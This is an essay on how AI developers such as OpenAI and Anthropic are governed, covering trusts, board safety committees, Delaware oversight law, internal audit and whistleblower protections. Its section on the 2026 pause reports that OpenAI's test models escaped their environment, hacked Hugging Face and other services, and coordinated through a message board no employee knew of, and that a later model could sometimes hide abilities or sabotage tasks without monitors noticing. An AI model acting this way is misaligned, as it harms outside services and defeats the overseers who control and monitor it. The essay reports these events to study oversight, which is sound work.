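Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter argue that there should be a check on the people who guard a company's mission. Their paper, which Gioino (2026) describes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, starts with the example of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream brand in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to independent directors who chose their own successors. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold a total of almost $1 billion in Unilever holdings.

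In 2022 Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Unilever later split off its ice cream business. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors hurt both investors and their own cause. They say the same of OpenAI's old board, which fired Altman. He ended up back in charge, and the directors most concerned about safety left the board.

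Fried therefore prefers Anthropic's design, in which a large enough majority of investors can end the trust and remove its directors. He expects that trustees who know this will push the company toward what they favor, but stop before investors use that power. He considers OpenAI's current directors hardly more constrained than those of 2023, though he doesn't expect them to do anything drastic soon. He admits that nobody has tested Anthropic's arrangement under pressure.

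The evidence for this argument is thin. Gioino reports that Unilever lost at least $20 billion in market value in the months after the boycotts began, but much of that probably had other causes, including an unpopular attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business that became public in January 2022. At OpenAI, if the directors had done nothing, Altman would have stayed in charge anyway, and the public would have learned less about how the board worked. Their failure also helped make the nonprofit's role a public issue, and two attorneys general later took a close interest in it.

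Gioino also writes that only three companies have ever had guardians who could override investors, but that is true only on a narrow definition. Foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and colleagues, found that foundation-controlled companies replaced their managers less often and survived longer than others. In late 2025 the foundation that controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk pushed out the chair and most of the outside directors within about a month. But these foundations own large stakes and usually want the company to make money. Their example shows that a foundation can prevail over a board, but not that it could do so when asking the company to give up profits.

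Critics have the opposite worry about Anthropic. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another forum post, argues that the trust may have little power if stockholders can change it without the trustees' consent. Trustees with no financial stake make a difference only when they disagree with investors. If investors can remove the trust whenever that happens, the trustees can win small disagreements but not the large ones the trust was created for.

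Fried would reply that investors and staff can always defeat the people meant to restrain them, whatever the documents say, and that a formal procedure does less damage than a revolt. That seems right about OpenAI in 2023. But a company can also make a trust slow to remove, which is a middle option between a trust that investors can easily remove and a permanent one. Suppose a trust orders a six-month pause for safety tests, and investors need a large majority and a year's notice to remove it. They could still get rid of trustees who kept making bad decisions, but the company would have time to finish the tests. OpenAI's limit on how many directors shareholders can remove in a year works a little like this.

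Fried made his argument in June 2026, before Anthropic's listing. Outside investors now have less than half of the general vote. If the procedure for ending the trust allocates votes the same way, they can't end the trust without the founders' support. The trustees would then have more to fear from the people who run the company than from outside investors.

### How the two designs compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
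|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The Foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders in effect choose three |
| Who chooses the controllers | The Foundation's own directors | The existing trustees |
| Who can override them | Two-thirds of shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors a year | A supermajority of stockholders can change the trust |
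| The controllers' financial stake | The Foundation has 26 percent and a right to more shares | Trustees may not hold stock directly |
| Who can enforce their duties | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | Anthropic and some long-standing groups of stockholders |

Each design gives up some independence or some knowledge of the company. OpenAI's Foundation has a right to see the company's research and models and to speak to its employees, and most of the Foundation's directors already attend the company's board meetings. Anthropic's trustees are further from the business and have no stake in it, but they depend more on what managers tell them. A combined design would have separate directors, as Anthropic has, and give them the Foundation's right to information and some technical staff of their own.

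The cost of caution also falls on different people at the two companies. If OpenAI's Foundation blocked a release and the company lost $100 billion in value, the Foundation would lose $26 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work. In a similar case at Anthropic, the trustees would lose nothing. The whole loss would fall on the founders, staff and investors, who would have good reason to be angry with the trustees. The Foundation therefore has more reason to hesitate before blocking a release, while the trustees would face more resistance.

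A controlling nonprofit or trust can err by blocking a safe release or by allowing a dangerous one. Investors lose money when it blocks a safe release, and they notice quickly and have a procedure for fighting back. They have no reason to use their powers against a dangerous release, because they expect to profit from it, and the people it might injure have no vote at OpenAI or Anthropic. The attorneys general could sue the OpenAI Foundation's directors for neglecting the mission, but Anthropic's trust agreement leaves enforcement to the company and its stockholders, who may have wanted the release.

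## Safety committees and the power to delay a release

Directors chosen by a trust or a foundation still have to decide about particular products, sometimes within days. Some boards have a committee that reviews safety and can delay a release. American company law doesn't require AI developers to have such a committee, but Delaware's courts have given directors a reason to want one.

### What the duty of oversight requires

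In the 1990s the health care company Caremark paid about $250 million to resolve charges that it had rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders then sued the directors for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement in 1996 and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system that gives them the information they need. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard in 2006. Directors breach it if they make no real effort to set up such a system or knowingly ignore its warnings.

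Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win on. But because liability requires bad faith, directors can't rely on the charter clauses that excuse carelessness.

The Blue Bell case, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shows what it takes for such a suit to survive. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so the court treated food safety as central to the business. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received repeated reports of contamination in the years before the deaths, but the minutes showed that directors heard only good news about hygiene. The company answered that it had followed federal food rules and that managers had briefed the board on operations. The court held that neither fact meant the directors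 themselves had tried to monitor safety.

The Boeing ruling of 2021 followed the same reasoning. The shareholders' complaint said the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular agenda item for it. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. The complaint also said that the directors treated the first 737 MAX crash largely as a public relations problem and did not seriously consider grounding the aircraft until after the second.

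Boeing set up a board committee on aerospace safety in 2019. More than four years later, in January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight because factory workers had not put back four bolts. The committee may have prevented other accidents, but having such a committee doesn't guarantee that directors learn what happens on the factory floor.

Directors can comply with the duty quite easily by putting the main danger on the agenda, requiring managers to report bad news, keeping minutes and responding to serious warnings. Even a weak system may be enough. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to break into government agencies. The complaint alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for 26 months. The judge thought the board's reporting system was poor but did not infer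 bad faith from that, and the company had not broken any cybersecurity law.

The duty of oversight requires even less of the decision itself. Directors meet it if they hear that a model has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, discuss the risk for an hour and then approve the release, provided the release is legal.

New statutes could make the duty somewhat stronger for AI developers, because Delaware directors may not knowingly let their company break the law. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it's unclear what counts as a violation. If a board knowingly let managers skip a promised test, the state could fine the company and shareholders could sue the directors, which gives companies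 a reason to promise very little.

### How a safety committee should work

The power to delay a release is most useful when the people who hold it don't own shares. In the worked example, a release had a 10 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, of which the company could pay only $100 billion. Suppose another three months of testing would cost the company $6 billion and catch half of all dangerous models. The tests would save society $50 billion on average, but they would save the company only $5 billion (0.1 × 0.5 × $100 billion), so directors who thought only of shareholders would skip them.

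To decide well whether to delay a release, a committee needs evidence not selected by the project's supporters. Managers can write a summary, but the people who ran the tests should send the committee their full results and their own recommendation. They should also list the tests they had no time to run. If outside experts examined the model, they should send their report directly to the committee.

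The board should decide in advance which events require the committee to meet. A launch date is a late trigger, since a dangerous model can cause harm while the company is still testing it. Better triggers include the start of an unusually large training run, a test result above a set level, and any incident in which a model gets around its restrictions.

The rules also have to cover what happens if the committee does nothing. If a release can go ahead unless the committee objects, managers can send a 200-page report on Thursday evening and launch on Monday, before the committee has time to read it. Requiring recorded approval prevents this, but a slow committee can then hold up harmless products. A workable rule is to require approval and give the committee a deadline, after which the full board must meet and vote.

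Someone has to be able to overrule a committee that makes a bad decision, and the full board is the natural choice. The board can make this power harder to abuse by requiring itself to send written reasons for overruling the committee to whoever appoints the directors, such as a trust. Managers should not be able to overrule the committee.

Finally, the committee needs a few technical employees of its own who have access to the models, and a budget that managers can't cut during a dispute. Without these, its members can't check the answers to their questions.

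### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its safety committee in May 2024. The head of its long-term safety team had resigned a few weeks earlier, and OpenAI had effectively disbanded the team, according to Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024) names its leaders as Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee could only make recommendations to the board. Altman was therefore helping to review safeguards he was responsible for as chief executive, and would then consider the committee's recommendations as a director.

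Sam Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, with Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone as members. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns. OpenAI called it an "independent Board oversight committee" (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*), but all four members also sat on OpenAI's board, and the committee shared the power to delay with the full board. OpenAI did not explain what would happen if the two disagreed.

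The attorneys general's October 2025 terms made the committee's powers much harder to take away. According to Delaware's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even when it falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he has "full observation rights" at its meetings and can see the safety information it receives, according to Fortune (2025). He said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He declined to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

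In ordinary cases, a release doesn't need approval from the board's committee, and it goes ahead if the members do nothing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees the leadership's decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* confirms that the leadership makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues add that the leadership can act without the advisory group, and that the board may review and reverse the leadership's decisions.

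Changes to the rules work in a similar way. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI promises to present material updates to the committee "for oversight", but doesn't promise to get the committee's approval first.

A common criticism is that part-time members without permanent staff can't check a company of OpenAI's size. Kolter runs a university department and D'Angelo runs Quora. OpenAI has not announced any technical staff who work only for the committee, so its members presumably depend on employees who report to Altman. Kolter does have the right expertise, having published well-known research on how to defeat AI models' safeguards. But he also has a conflict of interest in the same field, because he co-founded Gray Swan, a security company that has tested OpenAI's models. The work is probably worth little to OpenAI, but Gray Swan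 is small and may care a great deal about keeping OpenAI as a customer.

Kolter works part-time, like directors elsewhere, and can ask for anything the company's board sees. Directors of listed companies usually also have an outside auditor who checks the accounts and reports to the board's audit committee, but Kolter's committee has no obvious equivalent for safety tests.

### Who ordered the 2026 pause

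In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI had told the models to hack a test target, but not to leave the environment. According to KQED, Hugging Face found and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. OpenAI staff later said the AI agents had worked together for months by leaving notes on a message board no employee knew about.

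The managers didn't know about the message board, so a committee that depends on them for its evidence could not have learned about it in time.

OpenAI immediately stopped some of the work in its research clusters. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July attack. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Every earlier OpenAI model had been at least one level lower. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for Critical models during development, whether or not the company plans to release them. OpenAI halted Astra work that didn't meet the stricter security rules.

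On 18 August OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini writes that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

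OpenAI has not said who ordered the pause. Neither its two detailed accounts nor its *Safety overview* (2026) of the released model mentions the Safety and Security Committee. Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly explained the decision. According to thezvi, Altman told a reporter that the unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they did not reliably do what their developers intended. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also quotes him presenting the pause as a promise kept.

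Managers most likely ordered it, since the *Preparedness Framework* gives them the decision. The committee may have pushed them to do it, approved it afterwards or heard about it while it was happening. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that the committee did anything during these weeks.

The pause is good evidence for writing down stopping conditions early. OpenAI had set a limit years before, and when a model appeared to cross it, the company made considerable sacrifices to slow down. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Unlike NASA's managers, who kept waiving their hold on shuttle launches, OpenAI's managers did not waive theirs.

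But the episode didn't test whether the committee can stop managers who want to go ahead. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to slow down, because it had been through a public hacking scandal and was expected to sell shares to the public. The managers also seem to have decided when the danger had passed. Astra behaved better than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's tests, but it was harder to monitor. When testers asked it to hide its abilities or sabotage tasks, it could sometimes do so without the monitors noticing. A careful board could still have chosen to release it. If the committee discussed the monitoring problem, its minutes would show whether anyone argued for waiting.

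California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. His 2025 agreement with OpenAI requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, so he has reason to ask what the committee did and may get to read its records.

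OpenAI has since given its safety, security and research teams a role in stopping work. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. No committee of directors could act nearly that fast, but the committee could still help by reviewing every such alarm afterwards, including the ones that staff dismissed. Top executives still seem to make the larger decisions. In September Altman told employees that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

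### Safety bodies at other companies

Anthropic relies on an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer rather than a board safety committee. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, staff send reports on a model's abilities and safeguards to this officer and the chief executive, who decide together. Before a release, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust what they decided and share the reports. This gives people without a direct stake a chance to object, but neither body gets a vote on each release under the policy.

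Anthropic also used to promise to pause training if it could not make a model safe enough. It dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the world could become less safe if one careful developer paused while others carried on. This is a version of the founders' argument that someone worse will build the technology, and it could justify going ahead whatever the tests find. In August 2026, while OpenAI was holding back work on Astra, Anthropic concluded that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

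Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so Alphabet's board has the final authority. DeepMind's safety framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance, but it did so to settle a shareholder suit about antitrust violations.

Meta leaves release decisions to a group of senior leaders. It promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model could already do the same damage, Meta's promise wouldn't apply. Mark Zuckerberg also controls most of Meta's votes, so he could replace any directors who opposed him.

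Microsoft assigns risk decisions to named senior executives and audits its framework internally. One of its board committees oversees responsible AI as well as environmental and social policy, a broad remit for one committee. xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system that poses a serious risk. Since xAI's merger with SpaceX, SpaceX's board has had the final say, and Musk can choose most of that board's members.

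Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Each company's score on a criterion ranges from 0 to 100 percent, depending on how fully its framework commits it to the practice. The table shows four of the criteria and an overall governance score, which combines these with others, such as whether staff can safely report problems.

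| | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Internal audit | External audit | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 0% | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 10% | 12% |

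The median governance score for the 12 companies was 20 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75 percent, so most of the practices that the typical company lacks are already in use at other companies. Naver, a South Korean company, matched OpenAI's score of 90 percent for a board committee, and G42, an Emirati company, scored 90 percent for external audit.

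These scores measure what companies promise on paper, and a company can do more or less than its framework requires. OpenAI's 90 percent, for example, reflects its committee's strong written powers, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever used them. The ratings also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's were based on an earlier policy that included the promise to pause.

### A committee required by law

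Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require every AI startup to have a safety committee on its board. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and concluded that the unusual structures these companies had invented were full of conflicts of interest. A legal requirement would replace a founder's own design with a standard one, and a company could not quietly abolish the committee when it became inconvenient. Competitors would have to meet the same requirement, which weakens the argument that caution only helps less careful rivals.

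Audit and risk committees are good precedents for a safety committee. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress required the audit committees of listed companies to consist of independent directors. These committees hire and pay the outside auditor, receive confidential complaints from staff and have money for their own advisers. Since the 2008 crisis, large American banks have also needed a board risk committee, with at least one member who has managed risk at a large company. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) found that banks with stronger and more independent risk management before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it. But those banks had adopted their systems voluntarily, and bad loans hurt the bank itself, whereas a committee at an AI company would have to prevent harm that falls mainly on other people.

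The most serious objection to the proposal is capture. If the founder picks the directors and the directors pick the committee, a law requiring the committee may not make it independent. Directors who hold shares would bring the shared interest to the committee. A statute could require companies to pay members in cash, forbid members to own shares or work for suppliers, and give an outside body the right to appoint one member. Even then, people who meet the same managers every month for years tend to start seeing problems the way the managers do, so members should also serve limited terms.

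Another objection is that too few people know enough about AI to fill these seats. Many experts have worked for a developer, own shares in one or run a company that sells to developers, as Kolter's case shows. Requiring every member to be an expert would make conflicts of interest more common. One or two experts would be enough on a committee with its own technical staff, and the other members could be people with experience of refusing approval, such as former aviation or drug regulators.

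Directors might also worry about being sued. Under Delaware law, committee members are liable if they knowingly ignore a serious warning, and members who receive every test result will know about more warnings than other directors. The risk of a lawsuit could discourage good candidates or lead members to ask for less information. Lawmakers could protect members who delay a release in good faith and give a public official the power to sue those who ignore a serious danger. Normally, only shareholders can now bring such a claim, and they may have made money from the release.

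Managers' control of the evidence is harder to fix by law. None of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed promises to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference. Legislators could give the committee the right to see raw data and speak to any employee, but its members would still have to know what to ask for, and in July 2026 even OpenAI's managers could not have described what their own agents were doing.

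Fan and Nguyen rely on corporate law, but each state writes its own, and companies can reincorporate elsewhere, as Tesla did when it left Delaware. A state that required safety committees could lose its AI companies within a year. A federal law or a stock exchange rule would be harder to escape. Lawmakers would also have to extend the requirement beyond startups, because Google, Meta and Microsoft build advanced models too.

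### Internal audit that reports to the board

A committee can partly overcome managers' control of the evidence by having its own people check it. Internal auditors are employees who test whether a company's controls work as managers claim. The head of internal audit usually reports to the board's audit committee, which approves the audit plan and decides whether to hire or fire the head, while managers handle only the audit team's routine administration.

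WorldCom shows why the reporting line matters. In 2002 its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, was looking into odd accounting entries when the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the work. Sullivan was her boss and was responsible for the entries. She took the matter to the chair of the audit committee instead, and her team exposed a $3.8 billion fraud.

Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that internal auditors could find weaknesses in a developer's risk management and give the board a more accurate picture of it. They could also be a point of contact for employees with concerns. He warns that a badly done audit can create a false sense of security. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, whose listed companies include Tesla and SpaceX, does not.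 Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues scored, including OpenAI, got zero for internal audit because their frameworks didn't commit them to using it for AI risks.

Auditors could be useful without being brilliant AI researchers. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and, as it acknowledges, did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. An auditor could have found this gap by comparing a list of all these runs and tests with a list of the monitored ones. The board could then have asked why managers thought the others were safe. After each release, auditors could also check that staff had tested the version of the model that customers received, and that the results in the board's papers matched the original records.

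Auditing is slow, and much of it happens after the decision. Auditors can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but they may be unable to tell whether those were the right tests. Auditors at an AI developer would probably also receive shares like other employees, so the committee should pay them in cash and set the amount itself.

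## How conflicts come to light from outside the boardroom

Internal auditors report to the board, so the public rarely sees what they find. Outsiders have learned about conflicts at OpenAI, Tesla and xAI in other ways, sometimes years later. The table shows how long after each event the first public account appeared. Some cases are conflicts of interest, and others are warnings or decisions that managers had a reason to keep quiet.

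| What happened | When | How it first became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman owned almost 9% of Reddit when it made a deal with OpenAI | May 2024 | Reddit's prospectus, early 2024 | None |
| OpenAI saw models leaving a test environment | Late May 2026 | OpenAI's own report, August 2026 | 3 months |
| Two OpenAI employees warned executives about monitoring | Before July 2026 | Employees, through reporters, September 2026 | Several months |
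| xAI paid $885m to a SpaceX director's firm | 2025 | SpaceX's prospectus, by June 2026 | At least 4 months |
| OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2bn | 2025 | Leaked accounts, June 2026 | At least 5 months |
| Musk had Nvidia send X and xAI chips meant for Tesla | December 2023 | Reporter with Nvidia's emails, June 2024 | 6 months |
| An OpenAI director had twins with Musk | November 2021 | Reporter, July 2022 | 8 months |
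| xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation | May 2024 | Reporter with state records, August 2025 | 15 months |
| OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling its board first | November 2022 | Former director, May 2024 | 18 months |
| Altman owned OpenAI's Startup Fund | Late 2021 | Reporter with securities filings, February 2024 | About 2 years |
| Brockman wrote in his journal about making $1bn | 2017 | Court discovery, 2026 | More than 8 years |

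Reporters broke more of these stories than anyone else, but two came from official records that anyone could have looked up. Regulators were not the first to uncover any of the conflicts. The typical delay is probably longer than the table shows, because the table can't include conflicts that nobody has found yet.

### Secrecy agreements

Employees often know about a danger before outsiders do, but their employer can make it hard for them to speak out. Nearly all of them sign confidentiality agreements, which protect information a company has good reason to keep secret, such as its code. Some companies also ask departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company even if the criticism is true and reveals no secrets.

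In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI employees who left without signing that promise could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI soon dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise. Altman said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it.

The next month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details, but it is hard to fault them for this because they had said they weren't free to give any.

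In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC that the company's severance and secrecy agreements were illegal, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). An SEC rule forbids companies from stopping anyone from reporting a possible securities violation, whatever that person has signed. But an unenforceable clause can still keep people quiet if they don't know it is unenforceable. Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure, senators demand answers from OpenAI* reports that senators asked OpenAI for answers, and that the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the requests were not enough to undo the agreements' effect on staff.

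### What whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The companies may not punish these employees, or use a contract to silence them, for reporting a violation of SB 53, such as a false statement about a model's risks. The same protection applies when an employee has reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

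An employee can report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix it. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

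The law covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors and most other staff. It also doesn't protect someone who goes to a reporter or an outside research group.

California's SB 53 does very little to protect employees who report conflicts of interest. Suppose an engineer finds that the chief executive is steering contracts to a company he partly owns. SB 53 wouldn't cover a report about this, because the contracts probably won't endanger 50 people. An older California statute protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but a conflict of interest is often legal. Federal law protects people who report suspected securities fraud, which would help if the company had misled its investors about the contracts.

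In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that would cover contractors as well as employees. It would protect reports of a substantial danger to public safety even when the company had broken no law, and would stop employers from forcing disputes over these reports into arbitration. It would not protect people who go to the press. European law protects them in limited circumstances, for example when they have already reported a breach to the authorities and the authorities have failed to act in time.

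### The warnings and dismissals at OpenAI

In the months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The New York Times saw the messages and reported on them, and The Straits Times also published the report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). According to an extract reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), the employees said that OpenAI had added no security measures in response.

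OpenAI then had a second warning. By its own account, it saw models escaping from a test environment in late May and let the test continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. The summary also cites employees as saying that Greg Brockman and the head of information security, Dane Stuckey, make most of the daily decisions about security. Executives who gain from an on-time release were judging a warning that could have delayed one. Brockman's stake of nearly $30 billion doesn't prove that money influenced the answer to that warning, and the published accounts don't identify who wrote it. Nothing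 published shows that the directors or their safety committee saw the emails before July.

After the attack, OpenAI gave information to two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. According to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), OpenAI reportedly set the terms itself and let the groups see data from only one week of the agents' activity. Other researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts, which the senator's office cited to argue that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

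On 12 September Altman said it was a great idea to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". About two weeks later Brockman signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days after that, OpenAI fired three safety researchers (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable to people. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe.

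OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), a spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, and an internal memo denied that they were fired for raising concerns. The company did not specify the policies or the information involved.

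The researchers replied on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two advisory groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Balesni discussed his work with directors and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had permission to see an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to end that access, but it did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported the mistake within minutes. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

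OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). A company investigating a security failure can fairly object to staff discussing it in messages that delete themselves. But many people in security use that setting by habit, and neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide who is right.

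The dismissals can discourage other employees from speaking up even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had also fired two researchers for alleged leaking in 2024. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers and had earlier annoyed managers by sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Employees who can't tell which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them.

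SB 53 is unlikely to protect the three researchers' conversations with METR or Redwood, because neither is an authority or a manager. The two employees who emailed executives have a better claim to protection, provided their jobs involved safety and they had reason to fear a catastrophe or a violation of the law. But the quarterly report to directors would not have included those emails, because it covers only what comes through the anonymous channel.

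Members of Congress have had little success getting answers. Twenty-nine House members, led by Greg Casar, sent OpenAI questions about the attack on 10 August. According to Casar's office, OpenAI referred them to a conference talk, a blog post and the two outside groups' assessments. Casar said this fell short of the transparency they had asked for (Representative Casar's office, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). OpenAI also did not mention in its reply the two employees' warnings, which became public a month later.

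Twenty House Democrats sent 11 more sets of questions on 29 October, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared and why it justified firing them. They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply by early December. Democrats were in the House minority throughout 2026, and minority members can't call hearings or issue subpoenas (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*).

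### What shareholders can demand

A shareholder who suspects wrongdoing at a Delaware company can ask to see its records before deciding whether to sue. Section 220 of the state's corporation statute gives this right to anyone who owns even one share. The shareholder must have a proper purpose, such as investigating misconduct, and some credible basis for suspecting it. The shareholder who sued Blue Bell's directors got the board's minutes this way.

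Delaware judges sometimes used to order companies to hand over emails as well, especially when directors had done business informally. The March 2025 amendment limits most requests to a list of formal documents, such as minutes, papers prepared for the board and annual accounts. To get anything else, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the record is essential. If a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce the closest equivalent.

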